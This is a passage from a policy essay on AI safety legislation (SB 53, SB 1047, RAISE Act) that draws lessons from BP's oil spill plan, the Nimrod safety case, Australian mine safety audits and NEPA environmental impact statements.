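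As Clarke's theory would predict, BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) was more useful for the kind of spill that responders already understood. The quick guide at the front explains how to estimate a slick's volume from its colour, at 50 gallons per square mile for a silvery sheen and 1,332 for a dark one. But the plan had nothing on coping with a deepwater blowout, according to *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, a press release from PEER, an environmental group for public employees. The *Coast Guard Report on Response to BP Spill* describes a similar gap in the U.S. national response system, which had dealt effectively with about 1,500 spills a year since the law that set it up in 1990, but which planners had not prepared for an uncontrolled release from an offshore well.

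It also seems that few people read the plan carefully. The Associated Press' *BP Spill Response Plans Severely Flawed* reported that the plan listed a professor who had died in 2005 as a wildlife expert and gave several wrong phone numbers. Henry Waxman, the committee's chairman, said at a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing (2010) that one contractor had written the plans of all five major oil companies. Four of the five plans covered the protection of walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. Another speaker at the hearing said that 90 percent of the plans' content was the same.

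The companies did submit their plans for an official check, along with their applications to drill, and the Minerals Management Service, the federal agency in charge, approved every plan, according to the Portland Press Herald. But BP evidently got its approval without showing that it could stop a deepwater blowout. State and local governments, whose beaches were at risk, had effectively no part in the planning, according to Grossman's (2011) account of the commission's findings.

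The figure of 250,000 barrels a day was a falsifiable commitment, but it did no good because only a disaster tested it. A more honest plan would not have prevented the explosion, which the commission traced to mistakes by BP and two contractors. But it would have shown officials, before they issued a permit, that nobody had a proven way to cap such a well quickly.

### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. In 2004 and 2005, the defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team produced one for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Consultancy fees exceeded £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. BAE Systems and the project team concluded that the aircraft was safe. On 2 September 2006,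 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case therefore became a paperwork exercise, and its writers missed the main dangers. He called the work "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

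The Nimrod team had an independent adviser, so the lack of an outsider can't explain the failure. In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed what had gone wrong with the military's safety cases. They started from the assumption that the aircraft was safe, the people who operated it had too little input, and auditors examined only the process. That last fault is very close to Power's complaint. Nobody effectively challenged the conclusion by looking for ways the aircraft could catch fire.

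Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss, so his review does not show that safety cases are useless. He made this judgment in hindsight, but after a long investigation, and it implies that the same legal duty could have saved 14 lives if people had taken it seriously. He recommended renaming the documents "Risk Cases", presumably so that their writers would look for dangers rather than try to prove safety.

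### Safety cards in Australian mines

The BP and Nimrod cases came to public attention because people died, so they can't show how often plans fail. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, studied ordinary operations at 13 Australian mines belonging to two companies. They chose both strong and weak sites with the companies' help and interviewed 151 managers and workers.

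One company, called Minerals Inc in the study, had thorough safety standards, an electronic reporting system and regular audits at every site. Yet the worst of its five ranked mines performed twice as badly as the best. The eight mines of the other firm, Coal Company, showed a similar spread.

At one Coal Company mine, workers had to fill in a written safety card at the start of each shift and again before each new job, to make them think about its dangers. Miners readily admitted that they commonly took a week's worth of cards home and completed them in advance, so an auditor who counted the cards would have found nothing wrong. They complained that managers wanted the forms but got angry if anyone took time away from production to fill them in.

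These companies lacked honest information from underground more than they lacked audits. At the weaker mines, workers kept quiet about incidents because they expected blame. When some of the lowest-ranking managers stopped a job for safety reasons, a supervisor gave them a humiliating reprimand. Managers at the better mines answered complaints, and one of these mines had shut down production at great expense to fix a safety problem.

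Gunningham and Sinclair concluded that audits and reporting work fully only where people trust each other, and that heavy surveillance can worsen compliance for show. Their evidence that trust matters comes largely from interviews, and a bad safety record could itself cause mistrust. The formal systems also did not fail everywhere. Minerals Inc's injuries fell after it introduced its system, and Australian mining overall became substantially safer while such systems spread.

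### Who would notice under SB 53

California's SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework. In a November 2025 paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". The group argued that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions, and would probably reach only fairly egregious cases. It therefore wanted a federal law to require third-party verification, and pointed to bills in Illinois and Michigan with audit requirements. It also objected that SB 53 sets no standard for the commitments themselves, but its argument about verification would apply even if every company had promised a great deal.

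The three cases are better evidence that safety plans become paperwork than that outside checks prevent it. Officials approved BP's plan, the Nimrod team had an independent adviser, and Minerals Inc audited all its mines. Outside reviewers would add little to SB 53 if they only confirmed that the company had followed its own procedure. They would need to repeat or watch some of the tests and talk to the engineers in private. Reviewers paid by the company might also not report what they found.

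Defenders of SB 53 can reply that even a weak public plan gives people something to hold a company to. If a release breaks a promise in the framework, an engineer who thinks it is reckless has evidence of a violation rather than only an opinion, and the law protects reporting it. A journalist can compare the framework with the company's later reports, and a court can enforce a specific commitment. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes part of this, crediting SB 53 with letting the public and independent experts criticise what companies do.

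None of the three cases properly tests that reply, because none involved a plan that the organisation had to publish prominently. The House committee had to ask the oil companies for theirs, and every page of the committee's copy of BP's plan carries a request for confidential treatment. If BP had had to post the plan on its website in 2009, a reader might well have noticed the walruses in it. But an ordinary reader could not have discovered that BP was unable to control a blowout, and the most important claims in an AI framework, such as how well a safeguard resists attack, are similarly hard for ordinary readers to check. The mining study also gives a reason to doubt that staff will report the problems readers can't see. Many miners knew about the cards, but the people they told were visiting researchers who had promised them anonymity.

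### Where the predictions differ

Both sides expect companies to publish frameworks, and both expect some of the writing to be vague. They disagree about what happens afterwards.

| What to watch | If unchecked plans become paperwork | If a public plan gives outsiders a hold |
|---|---|---|
| When broken promises come to light | Mostly after an accident, or never | Often before anyone is hurt, through staff or journalists |
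| What happens when a promise becomes expensive | The company interprets it loosely and releases the model on schedule | The company sometimes delays the release or adds a safeguard |
| How frameworks change | The wording converges while practice still varies | Companies copy each other's precautions as well as the wording |
| What the first thorough outside audits find | Serious breaches that nobody had reported | Few breaches that staff or journalists had missed |

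The second row is probably the most informative, because a company loses nothing by keeping a promise that already suits it. A year without reported breaches would fit either view, since companies may have kept their promises or breaches may have gone undetected. Clean audits would also fit either view if the auditors had looked only at procedures. Illinois's yearly audits, which begin in 2028, could help settle the question if the auditors also examine the tests and safeguards themselves.

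## The view that a plan needs a legal standard of safety behind it

Even a flawless outside audit might show only that a company followed a weak plan. Suppose an AI company promises to hold back any model that crosses its danger threshold, then sets the threshold so high that no model will reach it for years. Outsiders could watch every test and confirm that the company kept its promise, but the plan would not have made anyone safer. Supporters of a legal standard therefore want the law to define what counts as safe enough, so that a company breaks the law if it writes an inadequate plan or ignores a good one.

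Americans for Responsible Innovation makes this argument against SB 53. The group says a large company could declare, in effect, "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks", because it thinks them unimportant. That example probably goes a little too far, since such a statement might not count as a framework. The group's stronger example is a company that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model people are already using. SB 53 requires the company to reduce that risk only if its own framework does.

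Legislators in California and New York passed bills that contained a safety standard, but neither standard became law. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and Governor Hochul had New York's RAISE Act rewritten.

### The first draft of SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The first text, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required a developer to decide before training a very large model whether it could make a "positive safety determination". It could do so only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties, or come close to having one. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later modifications to the model. A developer that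 made the determination had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

A developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability had to write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for the mandated plan. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that, if the developer followed it, either the model would not have such a capability or the safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harm. It also had to name specific tests and the results that would rule out the danger. The developer could not release the model while "an unreasonable risk" remained.

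The bill would also have created a regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to receive the certificates and protocols. The Division would have issued standards "sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks", and a protocol would have had to meet any further criteria in the Division's guidance. Developers would have had a general standard and an agency able to explain what the standard required.

Supporters of the safety determination couldn't easily answer the objection that a developer has to train a model to test it, but could not start training until it had made the determination. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22". *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a critique by the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, made the same complaint.

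The April version, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) removed it. In its analysis, the committee agreed that the timing was confusing and added that it made little sense to exempt some models from a bill that presumed all models of that size to be risky.

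The committee also amended the bill to prohibit developers from releasing a dangerous model, because telling them to "refrain" from doing so arguably required them only to try not to release it. It described the bill's requirements as "the bare minimum", since the prohibition would apply only where there was an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or massive economic damage.

### From assurance to care

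In August 2024 Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Calvin explains the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The old standard concerned how confident a developer could be that nothing terrible would happen, and the new one concerned whether the developer took the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. A company that took every sensible precaution but still could not be confident about its model might have met the new standard and failed the old one. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary broadly sympathetic to the bill, predicted that the change would reduce rigour and increase legal certainty.

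The version that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), used the new standard in several places. The protocol had to specify procedures that would fulfil the developer's duty to take "reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
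- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties or damage on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, in ways that would be a serious crime if a human did them;
- other harms of comparable severity.

The bill also banned companies from releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable such harm. Companies could not use such a model themselves either, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. For models in internal use, SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments.

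The bill also listed factors that courts could consider in judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its plan, how faithfully it had followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. A weak plan would have counted against a developer even if it followed the plan perfectly, and so would ignoring a strong one. Each year a senior officer also had to sign a statement assessing the risk that following the plan "may be insufficient" to prevent critical harm.

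Other August amendments made the standard harder to enforce. Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division and gave some of its work to an existing agency, whose safety guidance would have been voluntary. He also limited fines against developers, in most cases, to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings thought this significantly weakened the bill. A developer with a poor plan and no accidents would have faced little risk of fines. The attorney general could still seek a court order before any harm occurred, but Calvin notes that California courts grant such orders only where conduct threatens irreparable injury.

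### Requirements that a third party could check

SB 1047 also required the protocol to state its requirements "in an objective manner", with enough detail for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. This clause didn't depend on the meaning of "reasonable", and it was in both the February draft and the version that passed.

A promise to run a named test with a stated passing score would have satisfied the clause, but a promise to apply safeguards in proportion to the risk probably would not have. The bill also required developers to implement the protocol as written and to keep records detailed enough for others to replicate their tests. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

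Anthropic (2024) objected to some of this precision in a July letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee. The company, which had already written a voluntary plan, described such plans as "wet clay" and argued that nobody starting a training run of several months could list every test in reproducible detail. The August amendments partly met this objection by requiring developers to record specific tests before deployment instead of before training. The objection is weaker against other kinds of precision, since a company can say months ahead who must approve a release and what evidence that person must see.

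SB 53 contains neither the reasonable-care standard nor the objectivity clause, although a legislature could easily adopt one without the other.

### The RAISE Act before its amendments

New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the bill required companies to have reasonable safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and safeguards, and to "avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks". The state's attorney general could therefore have challenged a release as too dangerous even if the company had followed its plan exactly.

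Hochul's amendments removed both the duty to have reasonable safeguards and the limit on dangerous releases. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, describes other reductions. The original bill required a developer to adopt its protocol before releasing a model, while the final text does not require publication before release. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

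The final act's demand for detail also changes what the state can object to. Officials can argue that a company described its precautions too briefly or failed to take them, whereas the June bill would have let them argue that the precautions were unreasonably weak.

### Newsom's veto

SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante's history of the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

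Newsom (2024) explained his veto in a message to the Senate on 29 September. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and so applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He would not accept a solution that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

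In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, complained that Newsom had accused it both of not going far enough and of going too far. The two criticisms are compatible, since a law can miss dangerous small models while burdening harmless uses of large ones. But Newsom's objection that the bill covered only the largest models can't explain why SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no standard of safety, because SB 53 also covers only the largest models.

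Newsom's demand for evidence is a better explanation, since it fits the case for collecting companies' plans before setting standards. But in his message he did not discuss reasonable care or the objectivity clause, and he insisted that California must adopt safety protocols, with "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors. By November 2026 he was proposing baseline safety standards himself.

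### Knowing in advance what is reasonable

Developers and researchers objected more directly to the standard. Anthropic argued in its July letter that AI safety was too new a field for the state to enforce the quality of a plan before any harm had occurred. It said that best practices were still "the subject of original scientific research", and that officials might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. As evidence, it said that its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy and still found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product.

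The letter proposed instead that companies be required to publish a plan, but that the state not "prescribe or enforce what is in it". Before any catastrophe, officials could act mainly against companies that failed to publish or follow a plan or made false statements about it. If a plan that fell short of best practice materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability. Anthropic argued that this would reward companies for preventing disasters while leaving them free to choose their methods. It also argued that the approach should suit even people who doubted the risks, since they could decline to guard against them "at their own peril". But a disaster could also kill people who had no part in that decision.

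Researchers objected that developers could not know enough about their models to meet the standard. Brookings quotes a group at Caltech who called it "virtually impossible" to give the required confidence that a model could not cause catastrophic harm. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who later co-led the expert group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, warned that developers would have to "predict every possible use of their model". This overstated the bill's requirement, since the text at the time of the Caltech letter stated that reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". But the researchers were right that testers struggle to discover everything a model can do, and a developer might still not have known how much testing a court would consider enough.

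Such uncertainty can produce a lot of defensive paperwork. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, warned in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that developers would need lawyers to comply with "ambiguous and unreasonable requirements". A company that doesn't know what a court will accept has reason to document every decision, and SB 1047 made the quality of its documentation relevant to whether it had taken care. Engineers might then have spent time assembling a file for a future lawsuit instead of looking for hazards, much as the Nimrod safety case was written to show that the aircraft was safe. The comparison with other developers could also have encouraged companies to copy the usual plan, because an unusual precaution would be harder to defend if it failed.

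Neither SB 1047 nor the original RAISE Act took effect, so nobody can measure how much of this would have happened. Anthropic became less worried after the August amendments to SB 1047. In a second letter, to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it still feared that auditors checking for "reasonable care" might neglect the core safety questions.

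In its second letter, Anthropic also conceded the main point of those who want a standard, that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It preferred stronger incentives, such as liability or insurance, to detailed rules. But it thought detailed rules might make more sense in as little as two or three years, once the industry had better-established practices. On that estimate, the argument from immaturity would begin to weaken between August 2026 and August 2027.

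### The reply from negligence law

Supporters replied that "reasonable care" was nothing new. As the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) noted, California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide favourable to the bill, therefore argued that developers could already be liable for careless releases, and that the bill made clearer what a court would consider. Brookings adds that judges have centuries of precedent for reasonable care, which they lacked for "reasonable assurance".

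This is a good answer to the claim that no business can operate under such a standard, because every business already does, but it is weaker against the worry about knowing in advance. Negligence cases usually begin after an injury, when the court can examine what went wrong and ask whether the defendant should have prevented it. SB 1047 would sometimes have required that judgment before a release, about an event that had never happened. Precedents about doctors and factory owners establish the general idea, but not how many hours of testing a reasonable AI developer would do.

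The bill invited courts to compare a developer's conduct with what other developers did. That comparison would have helped against a company that did much less than its competitors, but it would have helped less if the whole industry was careless. Even then, a court could have found the common practice unreasonable, because the comparison was not conclusive.

SB 1047 would have changed the law in important ways. The attorney general could have sued without waiting for an injured person to do so, and companies would have had a duty not to release an unreasonably dangerous model even if nobody was ever hurt. Supporters who said the bill only restated existing law also risked weakening the case for it, because the public would have had little reason to want such a bill, even if companies had little reason to fear it.

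### What a standard would add to a checkable plan

A legal standard lets outsiders challenge the plan itself. If a school allows itself thirty minutes to evacuate, a duty of reasonable care lets parents argue that this is too long, perhaps by pointing to similar schools that evacuate in four. Similarly, an attorney general could have compared one AI company's very high danger threshold with its competitors' lower ones.

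The parents could not have learned from the standard how long the last drill took, nor could the attorney general have learned from it whether the company had run its tests. SB 1047 addressed this in other clauses, which gave the attorney general access to the unredacted protocol on request and required test records and audits. If a law required reasonable care but no plan, records or inspection, outsiders would discover most failures only after an accident.

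But a standard could improve the evidence indirectly by changing what companies write. SB 53 gives a cautious lawyer reason to prefer vague promises. Under SB 1047, vague promises would have been risky because a court could have judged a vague protocol to be a poor one, and the objectivity clause also prohibited vague requirements. The lawyer might still have advised modest promises, but those would also have been risky if the plan fell well below what other developers were doing.

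Courts would probably have found extreme cases easiest to judge. A judge could recognise that a company was careless if it did no testing for biological weapons risks, but would struggle to say whether 150 hours of attacks on a safeguard was reasonable when the company's experts wanted 200. A regulator with technical staff could have settled some of those questions in advance, but the August amendments to SB 1047 removed the bill's proposed regulator.

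Legislators who don't trust judges or officials to decide what is reasonable could still adopt the objectivity clause on its own. A company could then lawfully write a weak plan, but the plan would have to be precise enough for readers to see how weak it was.

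## Whether a plan's predictions can be checked: environmental impact statements

Even when a law makes organisations write precise plans, somebody still has to compare those plans with what happened. Environmental impact statements provide one of the longest records of attempts to do this. US federal agencies write these statements under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970, and they produced 10,475 in the first decade. The statements contain many forecasts about noise, fish, traffic and much else, and researchers have gone back years later to check which came true.

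### From proposal to lawsuit

The process starts when an agency proposes to carry out, fund or permit an action. A report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes three levels of review. Agencies exclude routine actions from detailed study, write a short assessment when they are unsure how serious the effects will be, and write a full statement when they expect significant effects. Full statements account for about 1% of an estimated 50,000 NEPA decisions a year, according to *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*, by Ruple, Pleune and Heiny.

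For most of NEPA's history, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, set the steps for all agencies. Its *Part 1502--Environmental Impact Statement* covered the statement itself, and companion rules covered comments and decisions. An agency first published a draft describing the proposal, the alternatives and the likely effects of each. The public, the states and other federal agencies then had at least 45 days to comment. The agency had to respond in the final statement by changing the proposal, correcting its analysis, or explaining why a comment deserved neither. At least 30 days later, it could sign a record of decision, a public document stating what it had chosen and rejected, and whether it had adopted every practicable way of avoiding harm.

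NEPA has no clause allowing citizens to sue, so people whom a project would harm sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. They typically argue that the agency ignored an effect or a sensible alternative. If they win, the court can send the statement back to the agency and may cancel the approval in the meantime. The defendant is the agency, even when the project belongs to a private company that needs a permit.

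### What the courts will enforce

The Forest Service wanted to permit a ski resort in the Methow Valley in Washington State. Its environmental impact statement predicted that the resort and the nearby development it would attract could harm air quality and a herd of mule deer. Many of the remedies it listed were only suggestions for state and local governments, according to a case summary by AASHTO, an association of state transportation officials. Opponents sued, and a federal appeals court held that the Forest Service had an "affirmative duty" to develop the necessary mitigation before it issued the permit.

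The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). It held that an agency must discuss mitigation in enough detail for readers to judge how bad the effects could be, but need not adopt a complete mitigation plan before it acts. The court explained that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort while expecting to lose the entire deer herd, as long as it had considered the loss openly.

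SB 53 is stricter on this point because an AI developer must comply with the framework it publishes. A federal agency breaks no law if its forecast turns out wrong, and it does not have to carry out a remedy it has only discussed. The Council's rules required agencies to implement any mitigation they had committed to in the record of decision, but under Robertson they could choose not to commit to any.

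The decision also matters for hazards that nobody has yet observed. The Council had once required agencies to prepare a "worst-case analysis" when they lacked important information about a project's effects. It later required them instead to examine reasonably foreseeable harms, including unlikely catastrophes, if credible science supported the analysis. The court accepted the change. The newer rule keeps wild speculation out of impact statements, but it could also exclude a real danger that scientists have barely begun to study. Much of the argument about catastrophic risk from AI concerns such dangers.

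In 2025 the Supreme Court made environmental impact statements harder to challenge. The Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency, had approved an 88-mile railway out of Utah's Uinta Basin, an oil-producing area. A lower court faulted the board for not examining the effects of related projects, such as more drilling at one end of the line and more refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. It held that the board did not have to consider projects separate from the railway in time and place, and that the lower court should have given the board "substantial deference" (Environmental Law Reporter, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, 2025). Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion summarizes the principle of judicial review under NEPA as "Deference" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review*,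 2025).

The court added that a judge does not always have to cancel a project's approval while the agency fixes a flawed statement, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*. Construction can therefore begin even if opponents prove in court that the statement is flawed. This weakens the threat of a lawsuit and gives agencies less reason to take critical comments seriously.

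### Going back to look

In the 1980s the political scientist Paul Culhane and colleagues set out to test agencies' predictions. They started with a random sample of 150 environmental impact statements filed between 1974 and 1978, and chose 29 projects that agencies had carried out, including dams, highways, power stations and housing. The 29 statements contained 1,105 forecasts.

Most of those forecasts were hard to test. Fewer than a quarter contained a number, almost two-thirds used only words, and another 11% predicted no effect. Only one of the 1,105 gave a numerical probability. The team also counted weaknesses in each forecast, such as a missing unit of measurement or an unclear direction of change, and found that only 14% had no such weaknesses.

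An environmental impact statement for a housing development in St. Paul, Minnesota, forecast that the local school system "has sufficient capacity" for the extra pupils. The nearest school had about 300 pupils at the time, down from almost 600 a few years earlier, so enrolment could have fallen further or doubled without contradicting the forecast. Culhane thought the sentence perfectly sensible, and it probably was for a planner who only wanted to know whether the area needed a new school, but it could not be used to test whether the agency was good at forecasting.

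The team then used agency records and 120 interviews to look for evidence on 239 of the predicted effects. They rated each case separately because the predictions were too varied for the statistical model they had planned to use.

| What the team found | Number of effects |
|---|---|
| The result was close to the forecast | 65 |
| The result fell within the range of a vague forecast | 64 |
| The effect was clearly larger or smaller than forecast | 35 |
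| The agency forecast an effect, but the data showed no clear one | 18 |
| The result contradicted the forecast | 15 |
| Other outcomes, such as disputed effects or effects that had not happened yet | 42 |

Only 27% of the forecasts were close, though just 6% were plainly wrong. For almost another 27%, vagueness was the main reason they weren't judged wrong. The team also resolved doubtful cases in the agencies' favor, because they thought the auditor had to show that a forecast had failed.

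One of the clear failures came from a statement on a housing development near a police firing range in Virginia. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had written that there was "no possibility" that bullets would overshoot the range. In April 1983 a few dozen stray bullets hit houses and gardens there. The forecast was definite enough for the incident to disprove it, but the same incident might not have disproved a statement that the risk was acceptably low.

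Other forecasts failed for reasons the forecasters could hardly have foreseen. The Army Corps of Engineers deepened a shipping channel near Boston so that larger tankers could use it, and the expected savings were the project's main economic justification. Fewer large ships came after 1977 than before, because the power station that was their main customer closed at about the time the work finished. An audit that counts correct forecasts can't easily show whether a wrong one resulted from poor analysis or bad luck.

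Forecasts of the most disputed effects scored worst, perhaps because the hardest questions also cause the most argument, and none of these forecasts earned the top rating. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a public plan will settle a controversy, since critics most wanted to rely on these forecasts.

Many agencies also evidently did not know what effects their projects had had. Adequate numerical data existed for only 53% of the 239 effects, and the gaps were often in physical and biological effects, which are the most central to NEPA.

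### Audits in other countries

Forecasts in a UK study were somewhat easier to test. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) examined 865 predictions from 28 projects by visiting sites, interviewing people and reading documents. They could test 488 of them (56%). Of those, 383 were accurate or nearly so, which is 79% of the testable predictions but 44% of all predictions. The 79% can't be compared directly with Culhane's 27%, because Culhane included vague forecasts in the total and counted "close" forecasts separately.

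Ralf Buckley's national audit in Australia was less favourable. *Who's Assessing the Assessments*, an article in the trade magazine Canadian Consulting Engineer, reports that he reviewed 181 statements and found their predictions less than 50% accurate. About 28% of the predictions he could test were completely wrong. These figures are consistent if the first measures average accuracy and the second counts outright failures. Two smaller audits in Western Australia found that 22% and 29% of the predictions they could test were inaccurate. The second audit also found that 14% of the effects that occurred had not been predicted.

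In these studies, the testable predictions in impact statements were often roughly right. Culhane's team found only three effects that nobody had anticipated, two of them minor and beneficial. Vague wording and missing records did more than bad forecasting to stop outsiders from checking the statements.

### Promises to do something

Statements also include promises about what the agency will do, and these were borne out much more often than forecasts in general. Culhane's team examined 35 promised mitigation measures and rated 22 as close to what the statement had said. The sample is small, but the difference makes sense, because an agency has more control over whether it builds a fish ladder than over how many fish use it.

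The best-documented promise concerned underwater blasting near Boston, close to petroleum storage tanks. The Corps of Engineers promised that no blast would shake the nearest building on shore faster than 0.5 inches per second, and hired a consultant to measure every blast. Over 36 days of blasting, only three readings exceeded 0.23. One of them reached 0.53, which the auditors rounded down and did not count as a violation. The consultant recorded nearly the same reading, 0.52, when a small child jumped on a carpeted floor in the same house. Because the Corps had specified a limit, where to measure and who would do it, a reader ten years later could still see that it had kept the promise almost exactly.

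The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) applies to projects that state and local agencies carry out or approve. It generally requires an agency to adopt feasible measures against a project's significant effects, whereas NEPA only requires a federal agency to discuss such measures. Since 1989, an agency that adopts these measures has also had to adopt a programme for monitoring or reporting on them. It must also make the measures enforceable, for example as permit conditions. If a city approves a warehouse on condition that lorries stay off residential streets at night, it must also say how it will check that they do.

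There is little systematic evidence on how often the mitigation measures that California agencies adopt are carried out. The agency that approved a project is mainly responsible for monitoring it, and a city that wanted a warehouse for its tax revenue may not check the lorry traffic closely. The state also doesn't collect the results from every project in one place, so a researcher would have to ask each agency separately.

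Evidence from elsewhere suggests that monitoring is often neglected. In the Australian state of Victoria, the minister sometimes sets conditions for a project instead of requiring a full statement. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Effectiveness of the Environmental Effects Statement Process* found that the responsible department had no comprehensive system to track whether developers complied with those conditions. In the United States, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA's Comments Improve the Environmental Impact Statement Process* concluded that the Environmental Protection Agency needed to verify that other agencies did what they had agreed to in response to its comments. A monitoring duty like California's addresses this problem, but it can also produce a document that nobody acts on.

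### The case for impact statements

Defenders of NEPA can accept nearly all of this and still think the law works. Culhane himself pointed out that Congress did not require agencies to write impact statements so that researchers could score the forecasts. He described three ways NEPA might improve decisions. His audit tested only the first, which is that the law brings scientific analysis into them. The law might also bring environmentally minded staff into agencies that had none, or expose the agencies' plans to outsiders.

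The third account is the strongest reply to the audits. A highway department that expects a lawsuit over a wetland may move the road before anyone sues, and perhaps before it publishes its draft statement. The forecasts in its final statement might be poor even though the road is much better. An auditor who checked only the forecasts would miss the improvement.

Some evidence suggests that this happens. The inspector general's report concluded that the EPA's comments improved the process. In 1996 Barry Sadler completed an international study of environmental assessment with the IAIA, the field's professional association, and concluded that assessment "can and does make a difference" to decisions. He described much of his evidence as circumstantial and drawn from a very small part of practice. He also cited a five-year review by the European Commission, which found that assessed projects were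 better planned and designed environmentally, though most of the changes were minor.

An audit of six projects in Western Australia offers more direct support. It found that once an assessment had identified an environmental problem, managers tended to act on it whether or not the prediction about it was accurate, and some of their actions prevented the harm. A prediction that leads people to prevent the harm will look like a mistake when it is checked against the outcome.

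Later reviewers were more doubtful. Cashmore (2004) reported that the practical outcomes of environmental assessment were "largely uncertain". Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019), in *How Does Stakeholder Involvement Affect Environmental Impact Assessment*, still found "scant evidence" of assessment's environmental, social or economic effects, although governments use it widely. The effects are hard to detect partly because an agency that drops a bad idea early leaves little evidence for researchers. Other laws on clean water and endangered species also apply to many of the same projects, so NEPA may have contributed little to a better design.

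The evidence supports a modest defence of impact statements. Outside comment improves the documents and probably some of the projects. It is harder to say whether the environment ends up much better off. The defence also depends heavily on outsiders seeing a proposal early enough to object and having some power over the agency if it ignores them.

### The federal rules since 2025

Both conditions have weakened. The Council on Environmental Quality rescinded its government-wide NEPA rules in early 2025, shortly before the railway decision, and finalized the repeal in January 2026. Each agency now follows its own procedures under the statute.

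The statute still requires a detailed statement for major actions with significant effects, and the agency must ask for public comments when it announces that it will write one. Amendments from 2023 set a two-year deadline and limit most statements to 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects. A 2025 law lets a project's sponsor pay a fee for a one-year deadline. But no government-wide rule now requires an agency to publish a draft for comment, answer the comments it receives, or carry out the mitigation in its record of decision. An agency may keep those steps in its own procedures. People can still sue over the final statement, but the Supreme Court has told judges to defer to the agency.

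The 2023 amendments also let a project's sponsor write the statement under the agency's supervision. The agency must evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for its contents.

### What carries over to AI plans

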